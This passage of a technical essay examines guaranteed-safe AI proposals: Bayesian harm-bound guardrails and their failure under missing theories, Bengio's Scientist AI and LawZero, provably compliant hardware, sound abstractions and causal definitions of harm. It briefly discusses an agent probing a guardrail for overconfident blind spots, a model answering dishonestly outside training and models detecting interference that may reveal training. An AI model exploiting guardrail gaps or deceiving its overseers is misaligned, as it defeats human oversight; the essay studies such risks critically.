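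The shortlist guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was near one, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The largest-product guardrail assumes independent data, which the bandit violates, and it was about as conservative as the shortlist with a low α.

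The theorem guarantees that the shortlist's estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 1 in 20,000. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because it exaggerated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

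The bounds did not clearly beat a simple average, even though the experiment favoured them. The true theory was always in the set, and there were only 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly.

### Approximating the posterior

Exact calculation is impossible for realistic theories. Just ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs without loops, and calculating the posterior of each one requires the total score of all the others. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to do most of this computation in advance, possibly together with Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random samples.

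A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds a theory step by step. Suppose we score four theories about the robot's braking distance by multiplying each one's prior by its likelihood. The theory that neither the floor nor the load matters scores 1, the theory that only the floor matters scores 12, only the load 3, and both 4. The scores total 20, and the theories in which the floor matters account for 16. A well-trained network first adds the floor to the theory with probability 16/20 and, if it does, then adds the load with probability 4/16. It therefore produces the theory with both factors with probability 4/20, which is that theory's posterior probability.

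The network has to learn these subtotals. The scores are like water flowing through branching pipes, and training adjusts the network's estimates until the flow into each unfinished theory equals the flow out. If the flows balance everywhere, the network's samples follow the posterior exactly. But training visits only some of the theories, so the estimates may be badly wrong in regions it never reached.

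Sequential Monte Carlo instead keeps a population of candidate theories. After each observation, it reweights the theories by how well they predicted that observation, copies the successful ones and drops the others. Under standard conditions, the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the population size. The cautious rules are more sensitive to missing theories. In the shortcut example, a sample of 100 theories from the posterior has a 37 per cent chance of missing the third theory. If it does, the average falls from 1.4 to about 0.5 per cent, while the largest-product rule falls from 90 to 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the shortlist is much harder than approximating the posterior.

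*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if neural networks can generate candidate Bayesian inferences, other methods can verify them reliably. This is true when the inference compares two given theories, since a program can recompute their priors and likelihoods. But recomputing them can't show whether the network overlooked a third theory that fits better than both.

The approximation therefore involves two separate limits. More data bring the posterior closer to the truth, provided the earlier assumptions hold, and more computation brings the network closer to the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the second limit. It describes the Predictor, the neural network at the centre of Bengio's current plan, and proves that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never be confident where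 the posterior isn't. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it meets in use. The paper gives no error bound for finite computation and acknowledges that any actual Predictor may be overconfident on some questions. Those questions will no longer be rare if an agent searches for them.

### When the true theory is missing

Both harm bounds require the true theory to be in the set, which is the assumption critics are most likely to reject. Bengio and colleagues themselves show what can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the set contains only two theories, the first giving heads a probability of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it makes the odds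 about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the false theories. With more flips the lead will eventually reverse, and the posterior will favour the other false theory just as strongly. If heads means harm, the guardrail will at times assign a probability of almost 1 to the theory that the risk is 40 per cent when it is really 50.

In less symmetrical cases with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which may be the wrong ones for safety. For example, two imperfect theories might describe what the robot's camera sees. Theory A includes no forklifts and treats an image of one as a camera fault. Theory B includes forklifts but models lighting slightly less accurately, so A gives each routine image 1.001 times the probability that B does. A forklift appears once in 100,000 images, and A gives that image a probability 20,000 times lower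 than B does. Over 100,000 images, the forklift image lowers A's odds against B by a factor of 20,000, but the routine images raise them by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The guardrail's posterior then puts almost all its probability on A, the theory without forklifts.

One reply is to use a broader prior. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require the set of theories to include a correct one, and defend this by pointing out that theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. This makes it more plausible that the set contains the true theory, but also gives that theory a tiny prior, because the prior falls exponentially as theories get longer. If it halves with every bit, a true theory of just 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For 95 per cent confidence, the shortlist then has to include every theory with a posterior above about 4 × 10⁻³². For almost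 any action, some bizarre theory on the shortlist is likely to predict a disaster.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a broad prior of this kind in an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that pursuing reward is risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually catches up with the best mentor's, and that the agent's own reward-seeking policy won't trigger any given event with a short description until a mentor has triggered it. The safety guarantee therefore depends on how the mentors behave. The paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

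A second reply is to replace exact theories with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. The worst case in a set gives a valid bound as long as the true probabilities stay within the set. For the coin, the set could contain every chance of heads from 40 to 60 per cent. No theory has to be exactly right, but a single fixed set does not change with evidence, so the bound on heads stays at 60 per cent however many flips are observed.

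Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, combines credal sets with learning. Each hypothesis is a credal set and may describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis could be that the ramp always has enough grip for the robot to stop within two metres, with no claim about forklifts. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst case that its hypotheses allow. Its update rule also accounts for what would have happened under observations that didn't occur, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan that was best at the outset.

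In 2024 Kosoy proved a guarantee for an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions whose outcomes follow unknown credal sets. For certain families of hypotheses, the agent's average reward eventually exceeds or comes arbitrarily close to what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes from within the sets. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended the approach to problems in which actions change the state of the world, but they did not address how much computation it would take.

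These results weaken the assumption about the true theory considerably, since they only need some hypothesis to be correct in what it claims, even if it leaves things out. But they don't replace Bengio's harm bounds. A guarantee about average reward over a long period allows mistakes while the agent is learning, and one of those mistakes could be irreversible. The guarantee is also weak if the only true hypotheses are vague. Bengio's 2024 paper lists a similar goal among its open problems, which is to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data.

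### Scientist AI and LawZero in late 2026

Bengio is pursuing the plan through LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that he launched in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial philanthropic funding at $40 million, while TRT World gives $30 million. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio was desperate about the risks of AI three years earlier but is now convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

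Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper describes the parts of LawZero's design, Scientist AI. A preparation step turns ordinary text into records of who said what, so that "the earth is flat" becomes "this website stated that the earth is flat". The Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer suggests hidden facts that might account for the data. Separate code, which people can audit, controls how the answers are used. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

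This guardrail uses the Predictor's average over theories, whereas the one in the 2024 paper uses the most cautious plausible theory. Suppose the risk of harm would be 0.001 if the robot stayed put. Taking the shortcut raises the odds of harm by a factor of about 15 according to the average, and about 9,000 according to the most cautious theory. Many possible thresholds lie between these factors, and any of them would allow the shortcut under the new rule but block it under the old one. The new rule will block fewer useful actions, but it gives up protection against harm when an improbable theory turns out to be true.

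The 2024 results bound the risk of an action in the real world, whereas the 2026 safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a limit despite its guardrail. The bound is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

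The paper argues that C should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, and that R should be small because serious harm would require a rare pattern of many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each misjudgement had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise one kind of manipulation, could cause all the errors at once. The paper also says nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

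The theorem does not establish that the world model is accurate. It measures danger by the ideal posterior, so a Predictor can count as safe even if the posterior misses a hazard. Unintended errors from a lack of data or computation are outside its scope. The paper also requires every future event to follow a causal mechanism that has already operated in the past, which excludes events caused by new mechanisms.

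Another objection is that training a system on true answers may not make it honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the most probable one given the system's own beliefs, and argues that an agent rewarded for true answers may still answer dishonestly in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor isn't meant to be an agent, and that its reasoning has to pass through ordinary-language statements that people can inspect. They concede that this solves only part of the problem, since the network might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

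The 2026 paper lists what the preparation step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and leaves empirical validation to future work. When LawZero launched, Bengio planned to use open-source AI models to train the system, according to TRT World. But the 2026 paper's safety argument excludes a Predictor that starts out as an ordinary language model, though experiments with one could still provide useful evidence, according to the paper.

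Researchers can already measure whether a predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, though consistent probabilities can still be wrong. If a predictor puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and the chance of a late delivery at 50 per cent in rain and 10 per cent otherwise, it must put the overall chance of a late delivery at 22 per cent. Scientist AI's training is supposed to enforce this rule. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models follow it without such training, and cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules of probability.

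LawZero's research page lists the Scientist AI proposal, a non-technical overview, and one experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. To test the Predictor, the 2026 paper proposes training many copies independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous copies are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

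## Building the world model from physics and expert knowledge

Engineers can derive a world model from the laws of physics or write down what experts already know, instead of learning the model from data. Physical laws hold even in situations where nobody has collected data, so a model derived from them could cover a ramp that the robot has never driven on. The most ambitious version is level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a simplified model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law.

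### What makes an abstraction sound

A sound abstraction includes every behaviour that the detailed model allows, and possibly more. Dalrymple and colleagues define it using a set X of detailed states with dynamics f, a set A of abstract states with dynamics g, and a relation a that gives the abstract states describing each detailed state. The abstraction is sound if

f # a ⪯ a # g

where # means "then". Their f and g return probabilities, but the idea is easier to see when they simply list the possible next states, in which case ⪯ means "is contained in". One can take a step in the detailed model and then look up the abstract description of the result. Soundness requires that the abstract model could also have reached that description by starting from the abstract description and taking its own step.

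Suppose an object's position increases by between 0.9 and 1.1 units per step, and the abstract model records only which cell it is in, where cell 0 runs from 0 up to 1, cell 1 from 1 up to 2, and so on. An object that starts in cell 0 is between 0.9 and 2.1 after one step, which may be in cell 0, 1 or 2. The abstract model therefore has to allow an advance of zero, one or two cells per step. After ten steps it allows 21 cells, from 0 to 20, although the object can only be between 9 and 12, in one of three cells.

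The abstract model is so loose because it doesn't record where in its cell the object is. At each step it has to assume the worst about this again, and the allowances add up. Smaller cells help:

| Cell width | Cells allowed after ten steps | Range of positions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | 0 to 21 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 5 to 16 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 9 to 12 |

All three models are sound, but only the one with the smallest cells is precise enough to prove that the object stays below 15. Such precision requires far more cells when the state has many variables. For example, making the cells ten times narrower in each of six variables, such as three coordinates and three speeds, takes a million times as many cells.

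A sound abstraction can fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but it can't prove that an unsafe system is safe, as long as the detailed model is right. An unsound abstraction can lead to a false proof of safety. If the modeller had rounded the growth to exactly one cell per step, her model would put the object in cell 10 after ten steps, and she could "prove" that it never passes 11 in that time, although it might be at 11.8.

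Calculations with intervals have the same weakness. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, Omohundro gives the example of computing x − x when x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval into ten parts narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. Another commenter objected that for a large language model such as Llama 3 405B, the intervals would become too wide to give a useful bound. Omohundro conceded that bounding such a network may not be fruitful. He would instead have the AI system write a simpler control program and prove that program safe. This avoids having to bound a large network, but the prover still needs tight bounds on how the controller's surroundings respond to it.

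### Hardware with proofs about its physics

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply this kind of proof to physical devices. They use the term "provably compliant hardware" for devices that have been proved to meet a formal specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a computer chip that runs only programs that come with a proof of their own compliance. Such chips could enforce "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a set of rules before allowing it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

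Tegmark and Omohundro pose the physical proofs as open problems, but a single memory cell shows what one might look like. Suppose the cell stores a 1 as 1 volt on a tiny capacitor, and the chip reads anything above 0.5 volts as a 1. The charge leaks away exponentially, and the chip restores it every 64 milliseconds. If the time constant of the leak is at least 100 milliseconds, the voltage never falls below e^(−0.64), or about 0.53 volts, so the chip always reads the bit correctly. The engineer can then model the cell as having only two states, 0 and 1, and assume that a stored bit doesn't change. This abstraction is sound as long as the time constant stays above about 92 milliseconds.

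The processor's designer can now rely on the memory without thinking about voltages, and a programmer can rely on the processor without thinking about memory cells. Each proof uses the conclusions of the proof below it as assumptions, so a mistake at the bottom undermines every proof above it. If an attacker heats the chip until the time constant halves, the voltage drops to 0.28 and stored bits change. The proofs about the processor and the software are still valid, but their assumptions no longer hold for this chip.

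Omohundro raises this problem in the same discussion. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. He concludes that the formal models must also include the ways their own assumptions can fail. This makes the models much larger, and someone still has to think of each possible failure.

Physics also rarely makes a failure strictly impossible. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip. If each cell had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flipped per hour, a chip with 8 billion cells would have a 0.8 per cent chance of at least one flipped bit every hour. Error-correcting codes can reduce this risk enormously but not to zero, so Tegmark's "impossible" is too strong.

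Tegmark and Omohundro describe problems that remain unsolved. Any physical device can be approximated as a computation, but nobody has a general method for bounding the error of that approximation and translating it into limits on what the device does. They also want sensors whose readings are provably valid. A hacker can alter the video from one camera, so they suggest checking several sensors against each other. If two cameras each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times, but the failures may not be independent, since fog can blind both cameras at once.

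Tegmark and Omohundro would also like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack on it. The device could erase its cryptographic keys when it detects an attack, though an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable the device. Even a proof about a chip's design wouldn't show that the factory followed the design. In one attack they describe, someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. The capacitor charges a little each time the chip runs a rare instruction, and eventually it opens a back door.

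Their case for this approach rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since a computer has finitely many states, they argue, if a safety property has no proof, somebody can violate it, and a capable AI system may find out how. This is right about the mathematical description of the computer. But even a memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ states, so a proof may exist without anybody being able to find it. The theorem also doesn't show that the physical machine matches its description, so an attacker could violate a proven property by heating the chip.

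A lock would be a modest first test. In the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced a formally verified lock that resists picking. A co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" took the other side. They agreed that the makers would have to produce at least three consistent copies. Another commenter noted that defining what counts as picking would be much of the difficulty. The co-author later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the six months after the bet.

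### Costs, revisions and initial conditions

Deriving a model from fundamental physics takes an enormous amount of computation. A gram of steel contains about 10²² atoms, so nobody can prove how a robot brakes by tracking each atom. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building the model in layers, much as scientists describe a fluid as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles. An engineer working with one layer can then ignore the details of the layers below.

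This answer works when someone can prove each layer sound relative to the one beneath, as with the memory cell, but often nobody can. For example, engineers measure the grip of a rubber tyre on concrete because they can't calculate it from the atoms. Omohundro says in the 2024 discussion that engineers' rules are already quite formal and that there are "heuristic arguments" for why they follow from fundamental physics. Such arguments may be good reasons to trust a rule, but level 4 requires proofs.

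Even so, physics reduces the number of measurements needed. According to mechanics, a robot that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The engineer can therefore measure b and calculate the stopping distance for every speed, whereas a purely statistical model would need separate data for each speed. But she now depends on the formula, which fails if, for example, the brakes weaken as they heat up.

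*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's best theories appear to be completely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them. Their reply is convincing for most machines. Relativity was a profound revision of mechanics, but it changes the stopping distance of a robot moving at 2 metres per second by less than one part in 10¹⁶, which is far less than the effect of a worn brake pad. It is harder to dismiss Goertzel's suspicion that the only general AI design anyone could prove safe would need too much computation to run.

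The second major obstacle is that physics describes how a state changes but doesn't specify the state itself. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would be insufficient. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, it would be very hard for any software system to obtain models and data about initial conditions that are accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world.

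Dalrymple and colleagues propose inferring the initial conditions from observations and representing the remaining doubt with both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. In the simplest case, the proof covers every state that the measurements allow. Suppose the robot approaches a shelf at a measured 2 metres per second, but its true speed may be up to 0.1 metres per second higher. Its braking rate is between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, it needs 2.1²/(2 × 1.8), or about 1.23 metres, to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the robot must start braking by the time the sensor reads 1.28 metres.

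The formula comes from physics, but all the ranges come from measurement. If the robot meets a wet patch where it can slow by only 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs 4.41 metres to stop, and the proof doesn't apply because the patch lies outside the assumed range. The engineer could widen the range, but then the robot would have to start braking more than four metres from every shelf unless it could tell where the floor was wet. To avoid this, she needs information about the floor, which more accurate physics wouldn't provide.

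### Models that experts assemble

Most engineers skip the derivation from fundamental physics and write down the relationships they trust. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hand-built models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, as well as simulators of epidemics and particle collisions. They expect this approach to give the best understanding of a model's assumptions and where it applies. They place such models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. A hand-written model doesn't come with a proof that it follows from physical law, and without that proof it fits their own description of level 3, a model that experts have fully audited.

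*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests combining trustworthy sensors, a provably safe operating-system kernel and an expert-built model called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which defines how a car must behave to avoid causing a crash. The proof would show that, given correct sensor data, the car does only what RSS allows. It wouldn't rule out crashes caused by others.

A rule of this kind might set the gap between two cars travelling at 20 metres per second. Suppose the front car can slow by at most 8 metres per second each second, and the rear car reacts within half a second and then slows by at least 6. The rear car travels up to 10 metres before braking and up to 33 metres while braking, and the front car needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of about 18 metres is enough. If the rear car reaches a wet patch and can slow by only 3, it needs a gap of 52 metres.

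A reader commenting on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* objected that the road may be more slippery than the system estimates, or that the system may misread its layout even though every sensor works. The reader added that an obstruction may force the car to leave the road for a few metres, where the RSS rules don't describe what to do.

### A common modelling language

Experts in different fields also write their models in different mathematical languages. An engineer might describe temperature with a differential equation and breakdowns with a Markov process. A logistics planner might use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events occur. Modelers usually describe a machine that switches between modes, such as a thermostat, with a hybrid automaton, which combines discrete modes with continuous change.

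ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims for a single mathematical foundation for expressing and connecting all of these. Ammann argues that choosing any one existing language would limit what the programme could model. The foundation should handle continuous and even infinite-dimensional states, and dynamics that are deterministic, random or nondeterministic. Her team hopes to build it on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how objects relate and combine. She thinks one foundation can represent Petri nets, electronic circuits and hybrid automata because they are all diagrams in the category-theoretic sense.

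Suppose a refrigerated lorry carries vaccine that spoils above 8°C. A Petri net tracks the boxes from factory to clinic. If the refrigeration fails on a 30°C day, a differential equation gives the temperature after t hours as 30 − 25e^(−t/10). The temperature starts at 5°C and reaches 8°C after about 77 minutes. According to maintenance records, refrigeration fails on 1 per cent of trips, so the planner uses a single probability for failure, as in ordinary Bayesian modelling. Nobody knows exactly how often customs holds a lorry for longer than 77 minutes, but officials are confident that the figure is between 5 and 30 per cent, so the planner represents it with a credal set.

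If a failure spoils the vaccine only when customs also holds the lorry for that long, and failures and delays are independent, the risk of spoilage is between 0.05 and 0.3 per cent per trip. But a heatwave might cause both failures and delays. If the planner can't rule out such a link, the risk could be as high as 1 per cent, because every failure might coincide with a delay. A language that simply multiplied the probabilities would add an assumption of independence that nobody had chosen.

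Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL. In her plan, AI agents would store models, specifications and proofs together as structured objects instead of text files. The store would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and if two agents made conflicting changes, it would identify the constraint they had violated. This should help large teams keep their models consistent, but it can't establish whether 77 minutes is the right figure for a real lorry.

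### What composition proves

A shared language is most useful if people can prove properties of each component separately and combine the results, because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combined states, but analyzing each component separately involves only 10,000 states in total.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, develop a general algebra for such proofs with funding from ARIA. They build on a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s. Each component comes with an assumption α about its inputs and a guarantee γ about its outputs. Let φ describe the component's safe states, u(s, i) be the next state after state s and input i, and v(s) be the output in state s. The engineer has to prove two things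 about each component:

- If φ(s) and α(i) hold, then φ(u(s, i)) holds, so an acceptable input keeps a safe component safe.
- If φ(s) holds, then γ(v(s)) holds, so a safe component gives an acceptable output.

She also has to check the connections by showing that the components' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumption about its surroundings, imply both every component's assumption and the whole system's guarantee. Capucci and Myers prove that the combined system then keeps its guarantee as long as its own assumption holds.

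This works even when components depend on each other. Suppose a chiller keeps its coolant between 0 and 4 degrees as long as the vaccine store is between 2 and 8, and the store stays between 2 and 8 as long as the coolant is between 0 and 4. Each component's output depends only on its current state, so the reasoning is not circular. If both components start in a safe state, both outputs are within range at the start, so both components are still safe at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

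For continuous systems, Capucci and Myers use Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its resting point, and it shrinks as the system settles, like the energy of a marble in a bowl. An engineer can use one to prove stability without solving the system's equations. Let x be the coolant's deviation from its target temperature, y the store's deviation, and a the disturbance from heat outside. Suppose that

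dx/dt = −x + a and dy/dt = −y + cx

where c measures how strongly the coolant affects the store. The chiller's team chooses φ = x²/2 and the store's team chooses ψ = y²/2. A little algebra gives each team a separate result:

dφ/dt ≤ a²/2 − φ and dψ/dt ≤ c²φ − ψ

Adding them gives a bound for the combined system:

d(φ + ψ)/dt ≤ a²/2 − (1 − c²)φ − ψ

If c is less than 1, the sum shrinks whenever it is large compared with the disturbance, so the whole system is stable. The coolant's effect on the store offsets part of the chiller's tendency to settle, and Capucci and Myers call the allowance for this the slack. With c = 0.5 and a disturbance of at most 1, the bound shows that the store eventually stays within about 1.15 degrees of its target. Solving the equations directly gives 0.5 degrees, so the modular proof is again sound, but its bound is looser than necessary.

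With c = 2, the same check fails even though the real system is still stable. The teams can repair the proof by replacing ψ with ψ/8, but then they can't choose their functions entirely independently.

Control theorists already knew that systems of this kind stay stable when connected in sequence, and Capucci and Myers use that result as their worked example. Their contribution is a framework that treats differential equations, discrete machines and some random processes in the same way. It also includes a rule that if a simplified model faithfully tracks a detailed one, a safety certificate for the simplified model carries over to the detailed one, which makes abstraction useful for proofs. They leave practical software based on the framework to future work.

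All of this assumes that each component obeys its equations and that the diagram includes every connection. If the chiller and the thermometer in the store share a power supply that isn't in the diagram, one blown fuse can stop both, so the store warms while the temperature reading stays at its last value. Each component's proof would still be correct, but it assumes the component has power.

### Models written by AI systems

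Experts' time is scarce, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having large language models write much of the world model as probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is code that can make random choices, so running it many times shows the possible outcomes and roughly how likely each one is. A language model could turn a written description of the warehouse into such a program, compare the program's predictions with the robot's logs, and revise the code where they disagree. Experts would then review the result.

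The program's main advantage over a neural network is that people can read it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to be readable by default if the language model has learned from code that people wrote. They place the approach at level 2 or 3, possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check the program. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

The danger is greatest in unfamiliar situations. Suppose the robot has carried loads of up to 100 kilograms, and the logs record its braking distance to within 5 centimetres. One program predicts a braking distance of 1 + 0.002L metres for a load of L kilograms, and another predicts 1 + 0.00002L² metres. They agree at 0 and 100 kilograms and never differ by more than 5 centimetres in between, so it is hard to tell from the logs which is right. For a load of 300 kilograms, the first program predicts 1.6 metres and the second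 2.8. More tests with ordinary loads wouldn't reveal the problem. An engineer who reads the code can see that the two programs treat load differently and ask for a test with a heavy one. The difference would be much harder to notice in the weights of a neural network.

In a 2023 talk, Tegmark described a case in which machine-written code was proved correct. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool then extracted the network's method as a Python program. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls it a toy example. The proof also depended on addition having an exact definition. A braking model has no such definition, so reviewers can check it only against observations and other models they trust.

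Ammann therefore gives people a large role in reviewing what AI agents write. The programme's goals include tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the braking example, such a tool might show that the two programs' results differ most for heavy loads, which nobody has tested.

### The systems ARIA wants to model

Ammann's May 2026 account of the programme lists many systems that the programme aims to model, including power grids, vaccine and drug supply chains, clinical trials, water treatment and robots that work around people. Her account gives no accuracy figures for a model of any of them. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is concentrating first on cybersecurity.

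Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because people designed the systems and can document how they work. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A proof about a kernel needs a model of the processor, whose behaviour is documented in its manual. A power grid is harder to model because it also depends on the weather and on when millions of people use electricity.

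Where causes are uncertain, as in models of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that the programme may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. This would catch real mistakes, such as people vanishing from an epidemic model between one day and the next. But a model can account for every person and still have the wrong infection rate. A drug supply model might track every box correctly but underestimate customs delays by a factor of three. To detect that error, the modellers would have to run the model on last winter's orders and compare the shortages it predicts with those that pharmacies recorded.

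## Defining harm in a causal model

Engineers can write a speed limit for a robot or a list of forbidden DNA sequences without defining harm, but a specification for a system that gives medical advice is hard to write without a definition. It has to distinguish damage the system causes from damage that would have happened anyway. If a patient dies after treatment, we want to know whether she would have lived without it, and a causal model can represent that question.

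### Interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Variables without an equation get their values from outside the model. For example, let R be 1 if a patient is robust enough to survive a disease untreated, and let A be 1 if she is allergic to a drug. T is 1 if the doctor gives her the drug, which cures everyone who isn't allergic and kills everyone who is. Her survival Y therefore equals R if T = 0, and 1 − A if T = 1. Suppose that half of all patients are robust, 20 per cent are allergic, and the two traits are independent.

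An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If doctors give the drug only to patients who aren't robust, every untreated patient in the hospital's records survives, and the drug appears to lower survival from 100 to 80 per cent. An intervention that sets T = 0 for everyone gives the correct survival rate without the drug, 50 per cent.

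A counterfactual is about what would have happened to the same person. Suppose doctors assign the drug at random, and a patient who takes it dies. From her death we learn that she was allergic, but we learn nothing about whether she was robust. We keep this information about her, change T from 1 to 0 and recalculate Y. She would have survived if she was robust, so the probability that she would have lived without the drug is 50 per cent.

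### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two things to a causal model. Every outcome o gets a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the person. The model also has a default utility d, which is roughly the level she could normally expect. An action x with outcome o harms her if two conditions hold:

- u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse than the default.
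- There is an alternative action x′ such that choosing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

Dalrymple, Halpern and colleagues propose this definition for safety specifications. The table applies it to a treatment with an outcome worth 0.4.

| Utility with the treatment | Utility with the alternative | Default utility | Harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
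| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No, because the outcome is above the default |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No, because the alternative is worse |

The last row shows why the definition needs its second condition. An operation that can only bring temporary relief leaves the patient below a default of good health, but it doesn't harm her if the alternative was death.

For the patient, the first two rows differ only in what she is entitled to expect, which is a value judgement. Beckers and colleagues compare a diner who doesn't tip his waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who doesn't tip in a European country where nobody expects it. The causal structure is the same, but only the American waiter's default includes the tip. In a more serious example, a diagnostic system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour. Her family compares the outcome with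 what a human doctor would probably have found, and the hospital compares it with what its policy of using the system could have achieved.

Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a strength and give no general recipe for choosing the default. But in a safety proof, it may let a developer obtain a certificate of harmlessness by lowering d from 0.6 to 0.3, without improving the machine, so someone other than the developer needs to set the default. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that implementing the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

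### Harm relative to a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the outcome with what would have happened under a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the system takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. For each one, the formula takes the utility that the person lost, or zero if she lost nothing, and weights it by its probability given what actually happened. For the patient who died of her allergy, with survival worth 1 and death worth 0, the harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

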